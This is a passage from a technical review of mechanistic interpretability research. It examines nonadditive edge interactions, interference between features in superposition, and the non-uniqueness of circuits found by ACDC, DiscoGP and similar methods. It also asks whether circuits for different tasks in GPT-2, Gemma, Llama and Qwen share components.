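| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For the AND gate, the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. For the OR gate, both separate effects are zero, although the two heads together determine the output. Slopes give the same wrong answers, since at x = 2 the slope is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. In the tiny transformer, edge attribution patching found neither input of the OR gate. Two other search methods found one of them, and which one depended on the search order or starting values.

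Researchers can instead start from the corrupted input and restore one activation at a time. This reverses the problem, because restoring one input of an AND gate does nothing, while restoring either input of an OR gate switches it on. An edge therefore probably belongs to an AND gate if only removing it has an effect, to an OR gate if only restoring it does, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

The researchers used this method to classify edges between components of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, and then removed one or two edges into the same node. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The result for single OR edges partly follows from the definition, because an edge only counts as OR if removing it has little effect. The labels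 also depend on thresholds, and if the search by removal keeps more edges than the search by restoration, some ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND.

AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and OR gates joined heads with the same function, which suggests that those heads serve as backups for each other. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, so much of this circuit's effect may be close to additive. But these results describe edges between whole components, and nobody has established that the same proportions hold for sparse features.

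Knowing the gates could help researchers decide whether two circuits are compatible. Suppose task A uses an edge that task B needs removed. If the edge is one input of an OR gate in A's circuit, the other input can take over, which resolves the conflict. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes using SAE features to check combinations of tasks in this way, but leaves this to future work.

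### How much overlapping features interfere

Superposition creates interactions even between features that have nothing to do with each other. Shi and colleagues split a linear reading of one feature into its own signal and cross-talk from the rest. Leaving aside reconstruction error:

reading of feature i = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

where vᵢ is the direction along which a later layer reads the feature, wⱼ is the direction in which the model stores feature j, fⱼ is its activation, and the sum covers all features except i.

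If the directions are random and have length one, their squared overlap averages 1/d in d dimensions, so a typical overlap is 1/√d. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, which gives 1/48, or about 0.02. Each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the contributions partly cancel. With k other features active at strength 1, the typical noise is

noise ≈ √(k/d)

The noise is about 0.15 for 50 active features and 0.21 for 100. Adding a second circuit with 50 active features therefore raises the noise by about 40% instead of doubling it. A later layer could still distinguish a signal of 1 from noise of 0.21 most of the time.

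The estimate is optimistic for three reasons. A single feature with an activation of 10 contributes 0.2 by itself. If the overlaps of 50 features all had the same sign, their contributions would add up to about 1.04 and obscure the signal. The directions of related features may also not be random. In some toy models that Shi and colleagues discuss, features that often occur together develop similar directions. This can help the network reconstruct them, but ablating one then removes part of the other.

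A threshold can remove small amounts of noise, but only if few features are active. For example, three features can lie in a plane with 120 degrees between their directions. When one is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active. Three circuits that each used one of these features would therefore pass separate tests but lose their signal when they ran together with the features equally active.

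Shi and colleagues report that guaranteeing accurate readings of features from a fixed linear map, whichever k features are active, requires a layer width that grows almost with the square of k. Running two circuits of equal size instead of one would double k and so require nearly four times the width. If a decoder instead solves for the active features on each input, the width needs to grow only about in proportion to k, but a single linear reading of the activation cannot do this.

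### Does a sum of features miss how they combine?

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that a network encodes both which concepts are present and how they combine, and that linear superposition leaves out the combinations. For example, "surprise" produces joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". On this view, SAEs capture only the concepts, and the missing combinations would explain many of their errors.

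To capture both, Claflin added two corrections to an SAE with 50,000 features for the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. One correction is another weighted sum of the feature activations. The other starts from a product for every pair of features:

Σ (vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) fᵢ fⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

where vᵢ is a learned vector for feature i and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, or by about 41%. Putting the reconstructions into the model also distorted its predictions about half as much as before.

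However, the products contributed little to this. The linear correction alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, the pairwise correction alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products gained only one percentage point. The linear correction is a weighted sum, and an ordinary SAE can represent it because one can add the sum's weights to the SAE's decoder vectors. Most of the gain therefore suggests that the original SAE was a poor fit, which does not count against linear superposition.

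Claflin stresses that the pairwise part uses only 3% of the parameters, but acknowledges that its gains largely overlap with the linear ones. A behavioural test gives weak further support, since it concerns one selected feature in one model. Claflin trained a second SAE on the pairwise part and selected a feature that responded to differences in formality and emotion. Changing its activation affected formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027), while changing the linear part produced no such interaction. The meaning of such features is also unclear, because the tokens that activated them most strongly were words like "that" and punctuation marks.

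The birthday example is compatible with linear superposition. An MLP block can combine "surprise" and "birthday" nonlinearly and write the result to the residual stream as a "joy" feature, which adds linearly to the other features there. Each layer's activations are still sums of features, but the effect of ablating both "surprise" and "birthday" is not the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

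### Computing with many features at once

If few features are active at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. A circuit also has to compute new features from the stored ones, which takes much more capacity. Theorists often study logical ANDs because they are simple and not additive.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of input features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are present. Averaging all neurons connected to both feature 7 and feature 12 gives a readout of their AND. Other active features can also set off some of these neurons, but this is rare if only a fixed small number of features is active. When the inputs are in superposition, the required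 width grows roughly with the square root of the number of input features.

The result is asymptotic, so it has little bearing on models of realistic size. Shi and colleagues calculate that even in the simpler version, where each input has its own dimension, one logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million features.

Small errors could grow exponentially over several layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. With these corrections, a network d neurons wide can emulate a logic circuit about d^1.5 gates wide on almost all inputs that activate few gates in every layer.

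They also show that a linear probe can detect each of two features even when no MLP block can make their AND linearly separable. A probe succeeds if a hyperplane separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, however narrow the gap. The AND is computable if a linear readout of each feature is always close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Successful probes for the parts of a compound task therefore don't establish that the model could compute the whole.

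Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit for architectures that can compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, given the right parameters. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, such a network n neurons wide can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs, even if it may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons, because the limit applies to architectures that must handle every possible list.

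Their construction comes close to this limit without errors, and its layers can be stacked to any depth. It assumes that at most two inputs are active at once. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the required width by about v × 2ᵛ × log m, where m is the number of inputs. For ten active inputs, v × 2ᵛ alone is 10,240.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the theory from single gates to whole circuits. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. But they had underestimated how errors grow over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this and estimates the maximum number of circuits as

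T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the width of the large network, d the width of each circuit and z the number of circuits active at once. Going from one active circuit to two cuts the maximum to a quarter.

Most of the noise comes from circuits that are not in use. Active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones that share neurons with them, and from the second layer on, this leakage returns as noise. The construction requires inactive circuits to ignore small inputs so that the leakage does not spread further. It also assumes that circuits do not depend on one another, but in compound tasks some circuits use the outputs of others. According to a footnote, the estimate may fail when circuits depend on each other in this way.

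*Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory with weights set by hand. It puts 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into an MLP with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector once per layer if a switch is on. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula would allow 62,500 such circuits if only one is active at a time, but fitting even 557 was hard.

With one circuit active, all 557 circuits beat a trivial guess for the first two of five rotations. With two active, the first rotation was the only one where all 557 beat it, and with three active, at least one circuit failed even there. The average circuit beat the guess for at least three rotations. Once the noise was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been inactive, those neurons added more noise and the errors grew rapidly, which the researchers call a "seizure". Layers that only remove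 noise might delay this, but the network had none. It also had no attention heads or residual stream, so the numbers do not carry over to language models.

It is unclear how often training leads to computation of this kind. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, but it describes dense circuits in a toy model of computing every pairwise AND. Another toy model, with 50 neurons, seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features separately, and achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes this interpretation. Shi and colleagues explain that the training target also contained an unintended linear mixture of the features, and that the model's loss advantage disappeared without this mixture.

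In a later experiment without this mixture, the result depended on how training penalised errors. With squared errors, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

Language models may also have fewer independent circuits than the theory allows. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that a model might store "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one shared group of neurons that produces "Paris", instead of in two separate circuits. If so, the circuits for the two facts would overlap, and ablating the shared neurons would damage both. Adding up the damage from removing each circuit would then count those neurons twice.

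## Does each task have one circuit?

A merge test treats the circuit for task A as a definite part of the model. If several quite different circuits can do task A, the result may depend on which one the search found. Researchers have mostly studied this question in neurons and in edges between whole components, so their results do not carry over directly to sparse features.

### Learning which edges to keep

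*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, one of the searches that remove edges one at a time. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, deleting each edge whose removal barely changes the result. Every deletion affects the next measurement, so the final circuit can depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

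A learned mask considers all edges together. Each edge e has a trainable score lₑ, and the mask either keeps the edge (1) or removes it (0). Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between 0 and 1 directly, because such a choice has no slope. DiscoGP, the method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, therefore first computes a value in between:

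sₑ = σ((lₑ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ controls how close sₑ lies to 0 or 1. The mask keeps the edge if sₑ exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability σ(lₑ). An edge with a score lₑ of 2 is kept about 88% of the time, and one with a score of −2 about 12%. The model runs with the mask's value of 0 or 1, but backpropagation uses the slope of sₑ, a substitution called a straight-through estimator.

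DiscoGP searches for a sheaf, a subgraph that can do the task when every other edge carries zero. An ordinary circuit, by contrast, can rely on the averages or substituted values that the removed edges carry.

### Two sheaves for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP to test whether a task has only one such subgraph. After finding a first sheaf R, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

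L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges in R

The first three terms favour a sheaf that gives the right answers, has few edges, and whose removal makes the model fail the task. The last term is the expected number of reused edges divided by |E|, the number of edges in the model. The λ values set each term's weight.

The main test was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the task with Mary and John. The search found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every example. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. Removing one of them left the model with an accuracy of about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

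The sheaves shared about twice as many edges as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 32,491 edges, would share about 46. The sheaves also had 64% of their nodes in common. A high figure is unsurprising because each sheaf used at least two-thirds of the nodes, but the two still differed more in their edges than in their nodes.

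Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds found sheaves that overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, covering grammar and Python documentation, the penalty produced pairs with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of at least 91%.

### Twenty sheaves and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times per task. On indirect object identification with the penalty, the sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20 sheaves. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

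However, 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 shared edges also reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look very much like a core. Within them, Chen and colleagues found a sheaf of three edges that reached 86.7%. Its edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to attention head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

They tested whether the full model needs these edges:

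| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0 |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9 |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6 |
| All three | 31.2 |

Removing any one edge barely affects the model's performance, but removing two lowers it by over 68 percentage points. If the effects of single removals were additive, the drop would be at most 0.3 points. The difference is puzzling because cutting one edge of a path should already stop the signal along it. Chen and colleagues do not explain why a second cut does so much more damage.

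On the full task, which mixes two sentence templates, the three edges seemed necessary as a group. Removing them from the sheaves reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them found no sheaf above 80% accuracy. In one template, the answer is the first name mentioned, and in the other it is the second. When Chen and colleagues searched each template separately, they found sparse sheaves that worked well without any of the three edges.

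They take this as evidence that even the group is dispensable. But within a single template, a sheaf can succeed by always outputting the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice, so the separate searches may have solved an easier problem. On the mixed task, the three edges still look like a shared core.

### Other search methods and another model

Other methods also gave unstable results. ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it examined the attention heads within a layer. Edge attribution patching returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences.

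With Edge Pruning, another learned-mask method, the overlap between circuits depended on the training target. When the circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum overlap rose to 34%, apparently because fewer circuits can meet this more demanding target.

The results on Pythia-160M were similar, but they are weaker evidence because the sheaves performed worse. For indirect object identification, 20 sheaves shared 39 of 11,470 edges and averaged about 80% accuracy.

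### A theoretical argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should expect a large model to contain many circuits for the same task. They assume that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, and that these contributions add. A circuit's effect is then a list of numbers, found by summing its edges' contributions on each prompt. Rounding these numbers sorts the circuits into boxes, where circuits in the same box have nearly the same effect. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must share a box. With enough circuits per box, two of them must also share few edges.

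If the full model gives the right name a logit 4 above the next highest, and a circuit changes every logit by less than 2, the right name still has the highest logit. Two circuits that both stay this close to the model will therefore give the same answers it does.

The argument has a gap because two circuits in the same box are only guaranteed to be similar to each other, and both could be equally bad at the task. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that they stay close to the full model. The assumption that contributions add is also doubtful when a search removes 96% of the edges, and the three-edge experiment shows how badly it can fail.

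The proof's counting argument also can't guarantee a match when there are too many prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per attention head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each prompt adds at least one number to the list, which at least doubles the number of possible boxes. With 157 prompts, there are more possible boxes than circuits. Similar prompts may produce similar effects, so many boxes could be empty and matches could still be common, which makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

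### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the accepted tests single out one explanation, which they call identifiability, a term from statistics. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits made no mistakes.

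Next, they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit fitted the neurons' activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates lowered the number, up to about four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, so requiring correct answers rules out very few circuits, and a language task is much more restrictive. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

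Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a network. Merging circuits is more demanding, because two circuits that agree on the original task can still behave differently when a second task's circuit is also active.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's usual name-copying heads, backup heads that do little during normal operation took over. Similarly, in the hydra effect, another component takes over after an important head or layer is ablated.

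Chen and colleagues argue that neither effect explains their result. They say that backups become active only after damage, whereas their sheaves are already active in the intact model and each supports the task. If they are right, redundancy is part of how the model normally works.

Their experiments do not establish this. Running a sheaf alone means setting over 96% of the edges to zero, which does far more damage than ablating a few heads. The removal test is also evidence against two independent routes. Removing the first sheaf takes away only 96 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. If the second were an independent route, the remaining 1,193 edges should still perform the task, but accuracy falls to about 46%, so the second sheaf cannot simply take over in the full model. Perhaps both sheaves need the shared edges, or the other 30,000 or so active edges interfere with the second sheaf.

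### Does the model use what the optimiser finds?

An optimiser that can choose among 32,491 edges may find a combination that works alone but has a different role in the intact model. The three-edge sheaf is probably an example, because it runs through head 7 in layer 10, one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score in the full model. The sheaf's success in isolation is therefore poor evidence of how the model normally produces the answer.

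Zero ablation can also make units seem more specific to a task than they are. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on the neurons' usual activity, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. A search based on zero ablation could likewise select edges only because the model depends on their usual activity.

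Yavuz also found some redundancy in otherwise intact models. For a two-step question about *The Lion King*, changing 12 neurons switched the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Among similar questions where changing all 12 neurons switched the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets were each enough to switch it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. But a group of neurons that can change an answer may not be able to compute it.

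*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. The researchers used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Some sequences contained common words and others rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from repeated searches with equally common words overlapped by only 38.5% on average, about the same as the 36.6% overlap between circuits for words of different frequency. Yet circuits from repeated searches worked equally well on each other's test sequences.

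The circuits also had a common core. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found under all five sampling conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but adding edges found under three or four conditions recovered nearly all of it. Counting only edges that appear in every circuit can therefore miss a shared mechanism, and the 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves may understate what those sheaves share.

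Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of the models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

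They distinguish three possible reasons for finding different circuits for the same task. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may be equivalent, or the model may have several independent routes. Their results support the first two explanations, but only targeted ablations could establish the third. The sheaves in GPT-2 small can be interpreted the same way. They show that a list of edges is not unique, but not that the model has several separate ways to do the task.

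### What non-unique circuits mean for merging

Chen and colleagues consider discovered circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but regard each as one realisation among many. A merge test on one pair of circuits is therefore a single sample. With 20 sheaves for each of two tasks, there are 400 possible unions of one sheaf from each task, and some may work while others fail. Merging two sheaves for the same task would be a useful first check, because any failure would have to come from the merging.

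Comparisons between tasks need a baseline too. Two sheaves for indirect object identification overlapped by only 18.5% when only the random seed differed, so an overlap of 18% between two tasks would be weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Sheng and Fu found that even the rule for breaking ties between equally scored heads can change the result.

In a containment test, a compound circuit may lack many of the edges found for a simpler task because it contains an equivalent circuit with different edges. As Makou and colleagues recommend, researchers can reduce this risk by repeating each search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They can also test whether edges from one circuit improve performance on the other task.

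Researchers could also search for one circuit that must do both tasks and match all of the model's output probabilities. Edge Pruning found more consistent circuits when it had to match all the probabilities, and the small networks had fewer valid explanations when they had to compute several gates. A joint search could still select edges that the model does not normally use together, so the circuit would need to be tested in the intact model.

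Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether sparse feature circuits are equally non-unique. Features might remove some of the ambiguity, since an edge between two whole components can carry several kinds of information. But a feature circuit also depends on the dictionary, so researchers would have to vary both the dictionary and the search to find out how much of a circuit is stable.

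## Do different tasks share a circuit, or only general machinery?

If the circuits for two tasks overlap, the model may solve both tasks in the same way, or it may need the shared parts for almost everything it does. The overlap only reveals a building block specific to those tasks in the first case.

### Early evidence for reuse

Merullo and colleagues compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small performed poorly on this task, and they searched for circuits only among attention heads.

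In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy a word from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ in the step between these. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads pass on which object the question is about, and this steers the mover heads towards that object's colour. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important 2% for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

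GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues took three of these heads and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and forced all four to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%.

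The researchers had to know the right answer to make this change, so the higher accuracy is not surprising in itself. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because the researchers did not alter those heads directly. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names. Changing the three inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%.

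Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to be different. Only 4 of the 18 components for choosing a later year, and 4 of the 16 for naming a capital city, also appeared in the coloured-objects circuit. The overlap is low partly because nine components in each new circuit are MLP blocks, which the original searches could not select. Counting only heads, the coloured-objects circuit contains four of the nine for years and four of the seven for capitals, while the circuit for names contains 25 of the 28 heads for coloured objects. The two original tasks still have more in common, but a fair amount of overlap between tasks seems to be normal.

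The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, some of the heads for names still behaved the same way on coloured objects, but they were not among the most important heads for that task.

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied much more similar tasks: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 small, the three circuits shared several important heads, including one that detects neighbouring members of a sequence and another that promotes the next member. The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding that next member, since ablating it removed over 90% of the performance on each task.

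They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives the remaining logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, and includes the circuit for indirect object identification as a control.

| Circuit | Numerals (%) | Number words (%) | Months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.0 | 48.4 | 113.5 |
| Number words | 87.4 | 81.1 | 103.6 |
| Months | 43.7 | 32.4 | 80.3 |
| Indirect object identification | −6.7 | −15.8 | −9.2 |

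The sequence circuits can partly replace one another, but the control circuit cannot replace any of them. This is stronger evidence of sharing than a count of shared heads. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. The number-word circuit handles numerals well, but the numeral circuit handles number words only half as well as the full model does.

A second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, is less convincing. Ablating the 80 to 90 heads in a sequence circuit ruined 92–100% of the model's answers to two-digit addition and subtraction problems, while ablating 100 random heads ruined 20–33%. Lan and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But they tested only sequences and arithmetic, so the same ablation might also have ruined grammar or factual recall.

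### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested this directly. They argue that a useful circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter on every example of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They tested five models: two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

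For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They did this once with whole components as units and once with MLP neurons, and used both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) to compute the scores. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

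reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

The second measure is necessity. Removing any large group of units damages a model, so the effect of ablating the circuit is compared with that of ablating a random group of the same size from outside it:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points that task A loses when the circuit for task B is ablated. Then

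specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks B

Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Ablating the random group lowers accuracy to 72%, and ablating the addition circuit lowers it to 27%, so necessity is (72 − 27) / 90 = 0.5. The addition circuit clearly matters. But if ablating other tasks' circuits lowers addition accuracy by an average of 60 points, compared with 63 for the addition circuit, the specificity gap is only 3 points, and there is little reason to call it an addition circuit.

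The real results depended heavily on the size of the units:

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse (%) | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical example. Mean ablation and zero ablation showed the same pattern.

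The scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Two teams studying addition, one with EAP-IG and one with RelP, would therefore probably find less similar circuits than a single team using EAP-IG on addition and science questions.

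### How much of this comes from the size of the circuits?

Some of the results for components follow from how the circuits were built. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is 24 components, and EAP-IG typically selects about 22 MLP blocks among them. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks are. The high consistency of these circuits is partly automatic for the same reason. Their necessity is also hard to interpret, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a random comparison group with the same number of them.

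Setting most of a model's MLP blocks to zero should make it fail at almost any task. If ablating either of two circuits destroys the behaviour, the specificity gap is zero even if the two tasks use those blocks quite differently.

These problems do not fully explain the small gaps. In the Llama and Qwen models, attention heads made up roughly two-thirds of most circuits, yet the average gap with EAP-IG still ranged only from −0.6 to 2.7 points. Circuits half as large were not much more specific. The main exception was addition, whose circuit was specific in most models at 1% of components. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much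 as the task itself, or more.

### Are sparse features a better compromise?

A dictionary feature should be narrower than an MLP block and more meaningful than a neuron, so feature circuits might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using one public SAE for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, with about 426,000 features in total. They held the reconstruction errors fixed and otherwise followed the same procedure, using EAP-IG.

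The feature circuits were much like the neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the increase over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. On Boolean logic and the science questions, reuse was only 2–5%. The clearest advantage of features was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

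A circuit that keeps only features that recur across examples can miss those that matter most in individual examples. In indirect object identification, ablating the circuit's 256 features left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own most important features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

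The model may therefore use the same method on every example even when consistency is low. "Mary" and "Susan" may activate different features that have the same role. A list of shared features would omit both of these features, along with the planning features for different professions. Feature splitting could make this problem worse, but with a dictionary four times as large, reuse was the same on two of three tasks and slightly lower on addition.

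These results suggest caution about merging saved feature circuits. A circuit of only recurring features may contain the frame of a task without the parts that determine the answer, while a circuit with every feature from every example would be much larger. However, the evidence comes from one model and one collection of SAEs, which left as much as 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer. Feature circuits may also overlap more when the tasks are closely related, since two subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M overlapped heavily.

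### Why shared parts need not mean a shared algorithm

Two tasks can use entirely different neurons within one MLP block, so the block appears in both circuits even though the tasks share no computation there. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for nearly every pair of tasks barely overlapped, even where the component circuits overlapped heavily. The two sets of science questions were the exception.

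Other parts may be common to all tasks because every task requires what they do. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, but they did not examine these 14 further.

The other three were attention heads. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, as heads commonly do when they have little to contribute. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt, where it focused on the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in indirect object identification. The third divided its attention between the marker and the prompt. The second head may well perform the same operation on all three tasks, such as fetching the relevant tokens. That would be real reuse, but it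 would not explain how the model adds. Even this role is uncertain, because the study measured only where the heads attend.

This makes the disagreement with Merullo and colleagues smaller than it appears. Their 78% overlap figure excluded MLP blocks, which account for most of the shared components in Llama. They also tested whether changing one group of heads had the expected effect on another. Li and Subramani's criticism applies more strongly to claims that rest on overlap alone.

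Even a large overlap does not guarantee that a circuit will transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as different wordings, and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 among the most important edges. Two variants of a task that requires matching entities to their properties had an overlap of 0.46, but the circuit for one was only 39% faithful on the other, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit.

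Circuits for different tasks can also overlap because the tasks share an answer format. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on a symbolic task also had effects on a version of the task in ordinary language. Since both versions require a yes or no, the experiment cannot distinguish heads that process the evidence from heads that produce the answer.

### Looking at connections instead of components

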